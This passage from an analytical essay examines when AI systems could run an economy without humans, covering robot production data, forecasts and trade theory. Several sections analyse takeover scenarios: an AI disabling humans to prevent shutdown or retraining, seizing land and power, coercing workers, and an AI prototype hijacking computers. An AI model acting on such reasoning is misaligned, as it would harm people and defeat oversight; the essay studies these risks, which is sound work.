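It could well be. His equipment data cover only about 70 groups of industries, so he assigns chip plants the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as electronics in general. The small share of capital isn't reassuring either, for the same reason that the hundredth of a chip in the earlier example wasn't. Later in the series, after estimating how fast solar power could expand, he says that robots and chips might be harder to scale up than energy.

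Suppose production of some essential chipmaking tool could grow by only 20 per cent a year. Once the economy had used up any slack, output of anything that needed a fixed number of new chips per unit would also grow by 20 per cent a year, doubling in just under four years. The successor's economy might grow faster if it used older kinds of chip or ran its AI more efficiently.

This is a serious objection to a yearly doubling but a much weaker one to self-sufficiency. Machines that expanded their chip industry by 20 per cent a year without human help would already be self-sufficient. They would fall short only if they could not make the tool, or could not make it fast enough to replace those that wore out.

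### The one task in twenty

Binder's reply about tasks that machines cannot do has the opposite problem. He argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because all the displaced workers could move to the remaining task.

Suppose that every product requires 20 tasks in equal amounts and that 100 workers are split evenly among them, five to each. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks. All 100 workers can move to the twentieth, which then has 20 times as many workers as before. With enough machines for the other 19, output can rise 20-fold. A few tasks that machines can't do therefore need not stop growth at once.

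Without humans, nobody does the twentieth task. Every product needs that task, so output falls to zero once any stock of the finished work runs out. In Cotra's terms, the machines haven't even reached adequacy, although they do 95 per cent of the tasks and the economy had grown to 20 times its old size.

Trammell and Korinek set out a more general model, in which $b$ is the share of tasks that machines can do:

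$$Y=\left[b\left(\frac{K}{b}\right)^{\rho}+(1-b)\left(\frac{L}{1-b}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the less extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Binder's 20-fold limit is the strictest case, where extra work on one task cannot make up for any shortfall on another. With $\rho = -1$, the limit when machines do 95 per cent of the tasks is 400-fold. But if $L$ is zero, output is zero for every $b$ below one. Automating 99.9 per cent of the tasks would allow far more growth while humans remained, yet output would still be zero without them. Production can do without people only if $b = 1$, when the formula becomes $Y = K$.

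Before that point, the remaining workers could become extremely valuable. Trammell and Korinek note that when an essential input is in fixed supply and machines become ever more plentiful, that input's share of income rises towards 100%. They add that this input could be a skill that only some workers have.

Such high wages would also give every firm a reason to automate the task. Binder expects that people would probably have found a way by the time the economy had grown 20-fold, which would take a little over four years if it doubled annually. He may be right, but this is a forecast about technology, and the input-output tables are not evidence for it. If machines could already do the task and only the law reserved it for humans, the machines could take it over once the humans were gone.

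## How close are machines to doing without humans, and why do forecasts differ?

If every human died tomorrow, machines would fail the removal test, because very few robots could take over the work people do now. But robots are improving quickly, and informed people disagree by decades about when machines could manage without humans.

### What humanoid robots do at work

Humanoid robots matter here because they might take over people's jobs without anyone having to rebuild the workplace. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months.

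Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts of 19,100 and just over 22,000 from two market research firms, and over 30,000 from an alliance that counted only Chinese makers. The head of a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. The International Federation of Robotics doesn't require a humanoid to have legs, but it excludes consumer and military robots. It found only about 7,000 sales in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*.

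Most of these robots do nothing that an AI population depends on. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted over 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the latest growth was in theme parks, shops and other public places, while factories and warehouses were still trying the robots out. The IFR's secretary general told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to train AI models.

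ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has gone further than most companies in using humanoid robots, with 15 loading parts into machines. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they handled over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 operating hours, with a success rate above 98 per cent. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The slower pace need not matter much, because a robot working day and night would load about 2,300 parts a day, compared with about 1,900 for a person on an eight-hour shift. But at that rate one robot could have handled the year's parts in under four weeks, so the 15 robots must have been idle most of the time.

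If 2 per cent of attempts fail, a robot working at this pace fails about once every half hour, and somebody has to fix the problem. The robots' work is also simple. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they can do jobs like fitting the wiring in cars.

Some robots already do a whole step of a job without people. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) reports that a robot at the Chinese battery maker CATL fits connectors and has completely replaced manual work at that step. It also repeats a claim by the robot company Figure AI that its machines sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in. A few of these steps belong to the AI production stack. A Shanghai factory uses robots to install memory cards, and the robot maker AgiBot has demonstrated one inserting the optical modules that data centres use for connections, according to City News Service's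 *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*.

### Factories, chip plants and power stations

Humanoids are still a small part of factory automation. The IFR counted nearly 5.1 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, and 603,000 new installations, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between these robots and the humanoids that get the headlines. Human workers far outnumber even the industrial robots. Shanghai's target for 2028 is 600 industrial robots per 10,000 workers, or more than 16 workers for each robot.

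It is harder to tell how far chip plants and power stations could run without staff, and Cotra and Lee have no figures for either. If Lee is right that chip plants keep people largely to handle breakdowns, a plant could run for hours with almost no human help and still stop for good once the repair staff had gone. People also still do much of the maintenance on power lines and fibre-optic cables.

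Their shared figure of tens of millions of people for today's AI population also remains a guess.

AI software can already spread without much help. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs on their chips. But like any copied model, it still depends on hardware that people keep running.

### Cotra's ten years and Lee's fifty

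Cotra and Lee are both forecasting self-sufficiency in Cotra's sense.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Possible | No figure given |
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | "Pretty unlikely" |
| Within 20 years | No figure given | Less than 10% |
| Median | Under 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure given | 10 to 20% |

Cotra's forecast starts with AI research. In her later essay in Planned Obsolescence, she expects AIs to be able to make some progress in it on their own within a couple of years, to matter more to it than humans a couple of years after that, and to do better without humans within another year, for a total of about five years. She thinks the resulting AIs could learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mostly be building enough robots and putting AI to use in enough places.

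Lee starts with the example of Starship's delivery robots, which he went to see six years before the conversation. They were wheeled boxes that carried lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a combination of thin profits, repairs and slow engineering work.

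Two or three disappointing products are a small sample, and lunch delivery was never an urgent need. Denain and Rivière give a counterexample in the small piloted drones made for the war in Ukraine. Production began in artisan workshops, without conventional factories, and grew to over two million drones a year after Russia's invasion. Physical industry can grow quickly when demand is strong, so the speed of robot production depends a lot on how useful the robots become.

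### Brains, hands and training data

Cotra thinks robots are not very useful yet mainly because their control software is not good enough. Lee would not be surprised if the software were ready within ten years, but he thinks the bodies are a long way behind. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because it takes just the right force, which a human hand judges with the help of a great many touch sensors.

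Collier raised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that today's sensors can't record what a skilled hand feels, so robots would lack the data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

Some recent evidence supports Cotra's view. The ZhaoFeng robots could not hold parts steadily when they arrived, but they improved through about 15,000 practice grasps and adjustments to their grip force and software. Denain and Rivière mention another company, Physical Intelligence, whose robots do high-precision tasks with simple grippers. In both cases better control made up for limited hands. But loading parts of a known shape is much easier than reaching behind a pump to find a loose bolt by feel, and a successor would have to do both.

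Better control could still take a long time. City News Service puts the data needed to train a general-purpose robot model at tens of millions of hours of real operation, and the data that exist at about 500,000 hours. The gap might close quickly if robots had useful work to do, since 40,000 robots each recording 1,000 hours in a year would produce 40 million hours, but most of today's humanoids don't do varied enough work. Lee also points out that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take.

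Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody could at any price, engineers are missing some knowledge, and it is much harder to predict when they will find it.

### Robots that break down every week

Lee thinks a robot would not be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor had worn out. A human body can keep working for decades.

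But a robot that is a bad purchase for a firm might be good enough for a successor. Suppose each robot works for 150 hours between breakdowns and another robot needs six hours to fix it. Repairs would then take 4 per cent of the robots' working time, which a successor could easily spare if it had the parts. If each repair took 150 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else.

The robots would also have to be able to make the repairs themselves, and replacing a worn motor inside an elbow takes good hands. So poor hands would make unreliable bodies a much worse problem.

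Little public evidence shows how often humanoids fail. City News Service writes that the average time between failures at ZhaoFeng has met the required standard, but it doesn't give the standard or the number of hours. All About Industries (2026) describes industrial reliability as "often still lacking".

### Who would pay to automate the last 1 per cent?

Lee expects firms to keep choosing specialised machines over humanoids. If a robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job cheaply, a firm can hire someone to bring it parts and fix it when it breaks. The firm might automate 95 to 99 per cent of the work this way and then expand, hiring more people for the rest. Its production would still stop without those people, as it would in the economy that automates 19 tasks in 20.

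Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over the leftover jobs together, a view she bases on the history of software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods that worked for little else. Then AI companies trained models on a very broad range of text, and the models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. She expects training on a broad range of physical tasks to work similarly.

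Lee himself gives a reason to think the last few tasks might be easier than they look. If robots were cheap and reliable but had clumsy hands, people could redesign machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

Whether companies would adopt this automation depends on how profitable it is. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects quick adoption because the AI industry is lightly regulated, likes new technology and is already automating its own research as fast as it can. If suppliers were slow to automate, AI companies could take over that part of the work. By the time AIs had every skill they needed, earlier systems would already be running much of the stack.

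This argument is persuasive for data centres and chip plants, but the incentive to automate the obscure parts of the network is still weaker, because no AI company could take over thousands of small suppliers.

Price is probably not the main obstacle any more. The research firm IDC valued the humanoid market at 740 million dollars for the first half of 2026, on shipments of nearly 25,000 robots, according to City News Service. That is about 30,000 dollars per robot, the same price Binder assumed for a robot body that could replace four workers, though today's robots do far less work than that.

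### How quickly factories could build enough robots

Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if, at the end of 2027, the robots became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. Precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force, are the parts in shortest supply, and current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Even so, they think global production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible.

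If factories made 3 million robots in 2031 and then doubled their output every year, the total would pass 10 million early in 2033 and 100 million early in 2036, ignoring robots that wore out. Cotra's ten years also end in early 2036, so her forecast is feasible as far as manufacturing goes. But if a successor needed 100 million robots, the robots would have to become good enough very soon.

It might need fewer, and production might grow faster. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. The Chinese company UBTech has already opened a factory where humanoid robots assemble other humanoids, according to Rzeczpospolita. But assembly is only the last step, and the robots would also have to make the reducers, motors and chips.

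Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. That is slower than the example above, but not by decades. His median forecast is 50 years, so he must expect developing the prototype, or automating the jobs it still can't do, to take roughly another 30 to 40. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly over when robots will be good enough, and much less over how fast factories could then make them.

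### A route without robots

Lee suspects that matching the human body may take an entirely different technology, and compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built aeroplanes that outdo birds in some ways, but they could not build a bird that lands on a branch.

One reason Cotra gives for expecting self-sufficiency sooner is that AIs might develop the microscopic self-copying machines she describes before ordinary robots are good enough. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect capable ordinary robots to come first, as in Forethought's three stages.

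Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly a superhuman scientist could invent something radically new, and robot sales are not evidence about that. Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on this route to self-sufficiency. Someone who agreed with Lee about everything related to robots could therefore still expect self-sufficient AI much earlier than he does.

### Asking language models for a date

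Yamakawa reached a date nearer to Lee's by a very different method. He asked language models five times, three times with versions of ChatGPT and twice with Google's Gemini, to rate the difficulty of his 21 technologies with and without human support. The scale ran from 1, meaning a few months to several years, to 5, meaning a problem might take over a century. He concluded that, at the current level of technology, AI would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent without human help. Human help could shorten this to several decades for many of the technologies.

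The ratings are weak evidence. Language models are trained on what people have written, so they may have repeated common opinions about robots. Four runs gave similar answers, but they were not independent forecasts. The model in the first run had no training data from after September 2021.

The forecasts also depended heavily on the scale. It defined level 5 as a problem with no known solution and attached "over a century" to that level, so a model that rated a problem as unsolved was in effect predicting a wait of over a century. Full independence also required all 21 technologies, including ethical judgement by human standards, which was rated one of the hardest. Such judgement would be very welcome in a successor, but not necessary for its survival. Self-replication, which it would need to survive, also scored as very hard in all five runs.

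The fifth run casts the most doubt on the method. Yamakawa used Gemini under conditions similar to those of the fourth run, but this time it rated the technologies as hardest to develop with full human support and easiest for AIs alone in space, where most would take a few decades. He suggests reasons why space might really be easier, such as plentiful sunlight and freedom from regulation, and these may be worth following up. But the method can reverse its answer from one run to the next, so we can't use it to determine which answer is right.

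Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions much, and adds that human forecasts sometimes lack clear logic too. Lee, for example, describes his own view as a strong intuition, and Cotra's dates are also judgements, not the output of a model.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee each named things to watch over the next two to three years. By late 2026, the results were mixed.

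| Sign to watch | Who would watch it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in the number of humanoids | Both | Yes, shipments roughly quadrupled in a year |
| Humanoids filling a growing share of ordinary jobs | Lee | Hardly, since most factory use is still on trial |
| Cheap robots that are easy to repair | Lee | Cheaper, but with little public evidence on repairs |
| Better robotic hands | Cotra | Impressive demonstrations, but no clear trend line |
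| Progress in general-purpose robot software | Cotra | Some, in demonstrations and a few real jobs |
| More automation across the AI production stack | Cotra | A few new steps, with no overall count |

The number of humanoids has changed the most. Lee said a rapid takeoff would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. China expects to make over 100,000 in 2026, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, so by his own test he should probably shorten his forecast somewhat.

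How much humanoid sales matter to machines' independence from humans depends on who buys the robots. Lee watched humanoids because they might replace the person who stands beside a specialised machine, and a robot that greets visitors at a theme park doesn't do that job. The founder of Unitree, one of the largest humanoid makers, expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than factories do. The IFR expects 655,000 new industrial robots in 2026, several times the number of humanoids on any of these counts, which fits Lee's picture of specialised machines with people around them.

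Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, electronics and car manufacturing in the first half of 2027. If factories buy large numbers of humanoids then and keep them running on every shift, that would be much better evidence for Cotra's view than the sales so far. The evidence would be better still if makers published how many hours a robot works before a person has to step in, and how many repairs other robots can do.

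## Would a self-sufficient successor still gain from trading with humans?

A country that could grow all its own food may still import some because its people can earn more doing other work. Similarly, a successor that could make everything it needed might do better by buying some of it from humans. This is a second argument that interdependence matters more than self-sufficiency, and it would apply even if machines could do every job in the supply chain.

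### Ricardo's theorem

Machines can become self-sufficient well before they reach supremacy, the point at which removing the humans would raise output. Until then, humans still add to output. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at every job.

Suppose one of the successor's robots can make 100 parts or provide 100 services, such as inspecting a pipe or cleaning a filter, in a day. A human can make 1 part or provide 4 services in the same time. The robot is 100 times as productive as the human at making parts and 25 times as productive at providing services.

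The robot gives up 1 part for each service it provides, because it could have made one in that time, while the human gives up only a quarter of a part. Because she gives up less, she has what economists call a comparative advantage in services, even though she is much slower.

Say that the successor wants 4 services a day and that the two sides trade at two services per part.

| | Without trade | With trade |
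|---|---|---|
| Successor (one robot) | 96 parts and 4 services | 98 parts and 4 services |
| Human | 1 part | 2 parts |

The human sells 4 services and gets 2 parts, instead of the 1 she could have made. The successor gets 4 services in exchange for 2 parts, which the robot made in the time it would have needed for 2 services. Any price between 1 and 4 services per part would leave both better off. At 4 services per part she would gain nothing, so the most the successor could gain from her is just under 3 parts a day.

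All this depends on the robot's time being scarce. A successor can copy its software as often as it likes, so its time is scarce only if it is short of something else, such as chips or energy. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers and is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers. If it is short of chips, every hour of computing it spends on steering a repair robot is an hour it can't spend on primes. It would do better to have people maintain the servers and give them in return something that takes little computing to produce, such as the formula for a vaccine.

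If an AI is short of chips, paying people uses up little of what it lacks, because people don't need chips to stay alive. But they do need energy, and an AI short of energy would do the maintenance itself because it could do the job with less energy than a person needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve, but they add that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips again. Binder's view that chips might be harder to scale up than energy gives them some support, though nobody knows which shortage would last longer.

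### When taking pays better than trading

Ricardo's theorem assumes that nobody can take anything from anyone else. But the human in the example needs land and energy to live. Suppose the successor could use them to make 5 more parts a day. It would then gain more by taking them than by trading with her, which gains it 2 parts at the agreed price and would gain it just under 3 on the worst terms she would accept.

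No price can make trade the better choice here. Without the human, total output would rise from 100 parts to 101, with services unchanged at 4. She would still have a comparative advantage in services, but her work would be worth less than the resources that keep her alive.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that people who appeal to comparative advantage overlook its assumption that everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but people sent them to glue factories when their work was no longer worth the hay they ate. European colonists could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the trade was not necessarily worth as much to the colonists as the land was.

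Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with a distant future in which superintelligent AIs surround the Sun with collectors. Some people find it reassuring that the AIs could let sunlight reach the Earth by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, who has 170 billion dollars, would refuse a request for 77 dollars, which is about the same fraction of his wealth.

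The comparison is a good argument that generosity isn't guaranteed even when it requires only a small sacrifice. It doesn't show that a successor would refuse to help, because rich people do give small sums to things they care about. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive would need few resources to do so. He thinks our survival would depend on the AI wanting this, and that we could not count on being able to secure it by trading our labour.

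### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, responds to some people's dismissal of trade with a superior AI on the grounds that we don't trade with ants. Grace argues that ants could do a lot of work we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks and keeping other insects off crops. We could not get most of this work by force, since all we can do to ants is kill them and take their dirt and crumbs.

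Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. A colony that size might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps 5 dollars' worth of sugar, which is probably less than a human cleaner would charge. The estimate is rough, since she bases it partly on how long meat ants take to strip a small carcass. But cleaning floors is among the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people, and they would be better value cleaning the inside of a pipe.

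Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants which jobs need doing or that they would get sugar in return, and an ant may not be able to keep a commitment for five minutes. AIs can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply to them. Trade doesn't take much communication anyway. Monkeys in Bali, for example, steal tourists' belongings and return them for food.

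Grace points out, less comfortingly, that ants can do things we can't, whereas AIs will probably eventually be able to do everything we do. She expects that people might keep various niche uses for a while even after AIs become very powerful. She also notes that trading with a creature that has no skills can still be worthwhile if it gets out of the way in return. If we could promise ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain.

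Her explanation works better for ants than for larger animals. People could communicate with horses well enough to get years of valuable work out of them, but the horses had no say in what they got in return. They got hay and a stable only for as long as someone wanted to keep them. So being useful and able to communicate is not enough to get or keep a good bargain.

A successor with overwhelming force could treat people much the same way. It could give them food and a bed in return for work, and close off every other way of living. People would be better off accepting than refusing, but only because the successor had made refusing so bad. One of Grace's examples of a useful message to ants, "go over there and we won't kill you", is closer to a threat than an offer.

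In the worked example, the human won't accept less than 1 part for her day's work because she can make 1 part herself. If the successor took away her tools, she might have to accept half a part. The successor would then gain more from the trade, and she would be worse off than if the successor had never existed.

A successor that kept people only because they were useful would have a reason to look for something more useful, and there are probably few jobs for which a human body is the best possible machine.

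### Contracts between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein think that the law could make trade more attractive than force. They are concerned with AIs whose goals conflict with ours and that might win a fight with humanity but could not be sure of winning. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. The owner has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to prevent this by disabling humans first. They describe the situation as a game with these payoffs:

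| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000.

A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce a contract to exchange some computing time for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. Property rights are essential because otherwise anyone could take what an AI earned. They don't think AIs need the vote, and they think giving AIs a right to copy themselves freely would make humans less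 safe.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange gives both sides 3 and leaves them able to trade again. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Peace is then better for both sides but not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself signal that humans meant to cooperate.

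Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today, and one review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from conflicts in which both sides were human and neither could replace the other's workers with machines.

The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each exchange counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 300. To be worth 5,000, the discount has to be under 0.06 per cent per exchange. With one exchange a day, that limit is about 20 per cent a year, so a moderately patient successor would meet it.

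The bigger difficulty is that the model's game ends after an attack, once the winner collects its 5,000. A self-sufficient successor would go on producing and would have the land and power stations it had captured. If these brought it 4 in every later round, while trade would have brought it 3, its total gain from trade would never overtake its total gain from attacking.

The damage from a war might not change this, because the successor would suffer it once and benefit from the captured resources every day. In the earlier example, taking the human's land and energy yields 3 more parts a day than trading with her. If seizing them destroyed 300 parts' worth of equipment, the successor would make up the loss in 100 days.

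The chance of losing everything is a much better deterrent. Salib and Goldstein say their argument fails for an AI that could win with trivial losses and almost no risk, but they think only an extremely powerful AI could do so. People might also threaten to destroy whatever a conqueror wanted, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. These are good reasons for a successor not to attack, but they depend on humans remaining dangerous, not on trade.

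Contracts also need a court that both sides have to obey. Salib and Goldstein write about AIs that live under human law, but a successor that had taken the leading role in civilisation might run the courts itself.

### Wages and property

Even if the courts work and nobody takes anything by force, people's wages could be too low to live on. If the human in the example earns 2 parts a day and her food costs 3, she starves even though both sides gain from the trade.

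Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage does not necessarily protect workers, because it is compatible with wages however small. He puts the chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years.

His argument starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

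$$Y = A\,L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a+b+c=1$$

$L$ is the number of workers, including AIs that can do any human job. $K$ is the amount of equipment and buildings, $W$ is the amount of land, and $A$ is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is $aY/L$.

Investment can increase $L$ and $K$, but not $W$. If workers and equipment both double while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by $2^{-c}$. With $c = 0.1$, each doubling lowers wages by about 7 per cent, and ten doublings halve them.

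Better technology raises wages, and with these numbers it would only have to double productivity over the same ten doublings to cancel the fall. Those doublings would take ten years at Binder's rate of one a year. Barnett thinks innovation may well keep wages up for many years, but he worries that in the near future AIs might multiply much faster than the factories and railways they need to work with.

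In the long run, he argues, technology will approach physical limits and land will still be scarce. If productivity grew by even 1 per cent a year, it would multiply by about $10^{129}$ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When only humans worked, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers would die and the survivors' labour would become more valuable. If AIs can replace human workers, wages can keep falling until they just cover the cost of running an AI.

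Low wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off, because people also have income from investments. The human in the example could rent her land and energy to the successor for 4 parts a day, twice her wage, because the successor would get 5 parts a day from using them. A neighbour who owned nothing would have only the wage, and would have to bid against the successor for food and housing.

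A human landowner whose land yields the successor 5 parts a day could become rich or be evicted, depending on whether her ownership is secure. Collecting rent does not make it secure, because the successor would save the rent by seizing the land. A successor that killed its human workers would lose their labour, but it could keep using land after the owner was gone. Salib and Goldstein similarly conclude that selling resources gives an AI a reason to keep the peace only until the resources have changed hands, so lasting peace depends on human labour remaining valuable.

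### Trade among AIs

So far the successor has had only one kind of robot, but a real population would have many kinds of machine, which could specialise and trade with one another. Copies of a single model might start with the same skills, but they would work in different places with different equipment. A group running a mine would need motors, and one plant making them for everybody would usually use fewer resources than each site making its own.

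Suppose a second kind of robot can make 50 parts or provide 200 services a day. It gives up a quarter of a part for each service it provides, just as the human does. If there are plenty of these robots, competition among them lowers what a service earns to a quarter of a part. The human then gets 1 part for her 4 services, which is no more than she could make alone. If she stopped working, the robots would provide the services on the same terms.

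A human could still gain from trade if the machines traded among themselves at a different rate from her own. She could make 1 part and exchange it for 10 services, instead of using the same effort to provide 4 services for herself. But one more seller would make almost no difference to the machines. Trade could therefore remain valuable to humans long after it had stopped giving the successor a reason to keep them around.

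Yudkowsky makes the same point with the example of selling Arnault a cookie for 77 dollars. Even if the cookie were worth that much to him, he would pay only if he couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. AI labour is already getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, and that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Those agents would compete mostly for computer work. There are far fewer robots for physical work, so people could probably sell physical work for longer.

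Trade among AIs might protect humans indirectly. AIs that made contracts with one another would want property rights to be secure, and an AI-run firm might oppose seizing human land because its own could be taken next.

The history of Portugal suggests that this protection could fail, because the Inquisition there seized one group's property even though doing so damaged everyone's trade. A historian whom Salib and Goldstein quote describes how the Inquisition took everything its victims owned, many of whom were merchants of Jewish descent, and used the money to find more victims. Other merchants could not recover what the prisoners owed them, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

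Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer, as people do, that humans perform certain tasks. They call this speculative, but if it happened, no machine could compete for that work, however little it charged.

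## Can a successor be independent while it depends on others?

Japan imports nearly all its oil but is still considered an independent country. It buys from several countries, pays them, and keeps a reserve. The third argument for interdependence generalises from cases like this. A successor might always need something from humans, but on this view its independence would depend on the terms of the relationship, specifically which side could end it without serious harm to itself and whether that let either side give the other orders.

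### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman developed the idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) to explain how Germany had gained influence over the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe by trading with them. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Germany could buy its tobacco elsewhere if the trade stopped, but Bulgaria had no other customer of that size.

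In Hirschman's account, a country has more power over a trading partner the more the partner gains from the trade, the longer and more painful it would be for the partner to adjust to losing it, and the more people there live off it. Germany often paid Bulgarian exporters more than the world price, so they had good reason to oppose any policy that might annoy the German government. Humans who sold to a successor could be in the same position. A town that lived by servicing data centres would probably lobby against a strike even if the successor never asked it to.

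An economy's size is a poor guide to this kind of power. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested Hirschman's predictions and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than its economy would suggest. Their measure compares how much two countries depend on imports from each other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Similarly, a successor that produced 95 per cent of the world's output could be in a weak position if the other 5 per cent included something it could not replace.

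Hirschman later criticised his own book for stopping there. In a 1978 essay he argued that a small country may want to escape a large one's influence much more than the large one wants to keep that influence, and may therefore try harder. This seems likely to apply to a successor whose survival depended on humans. Replacing them would be urgent for it, while most people would be busy with things other than making sure it still needed them.

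### Immediate losses and lasting ones

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of dependence in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how much a change elsewhere hurts a country before it has altered its policies. Vulnerability is how much the change still hurts after the country has done what it can to adjust. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to its own oil fields at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is much more vulnerable. In *The End of the Long American Century* (2025), they restated the general lesson that an unequal economic relationship gives power to the side that depends on it less.

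Suppose a successor and humanity trade with each other, and each produces 100 units a year. If humans withdraw, the successor at first loses all its output. It then builds substitutes at a steady pace, and after three years its output levels off at 5 per cent below normal. If the successor withdraws, humans permanently lose 60 per cent of their output. Each side would probably respond to a withdrawal by withdrawing too, so both would suffer these losses whoever withdrew first.

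| Time since the break | Successor's current loss | Humans' current loss | Successor's total loss | Humans' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 68% | 60% | 0.84 years of output | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 37% | 60% | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| 3 years | 5% | 60% | 1.58 | 1.80 |
| 10 years | 5% | 60% | 1.93 | 6.00 |

The successor is more sensitive than the humans but less vulnerable. For about the first 15 months, it loses more each day than they do. After that it loses less each day, and after about two and a half years its total loss is smaller too.

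Which side has the leverage depends on how long each expects the break to last. Humans could gain from threatening to stop work for a month, because the successor would lose nearly all its output in that time and humans a little over half of theirs. A threat to stop permanently is much less convincing, because over ten years humans would lose about three times as much as the successor, and the successor would know that they knew this.

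The threat of a short strike also gets weaker with use. After a year's strike, a successor would be a third of the way to replacing the strikers, and it could keep that progress when the strike ended. It could finish the rest while trade continued, at no risk. After that, it would lose 5 per cent from the first day of the next strike.

### What a stockpile buys

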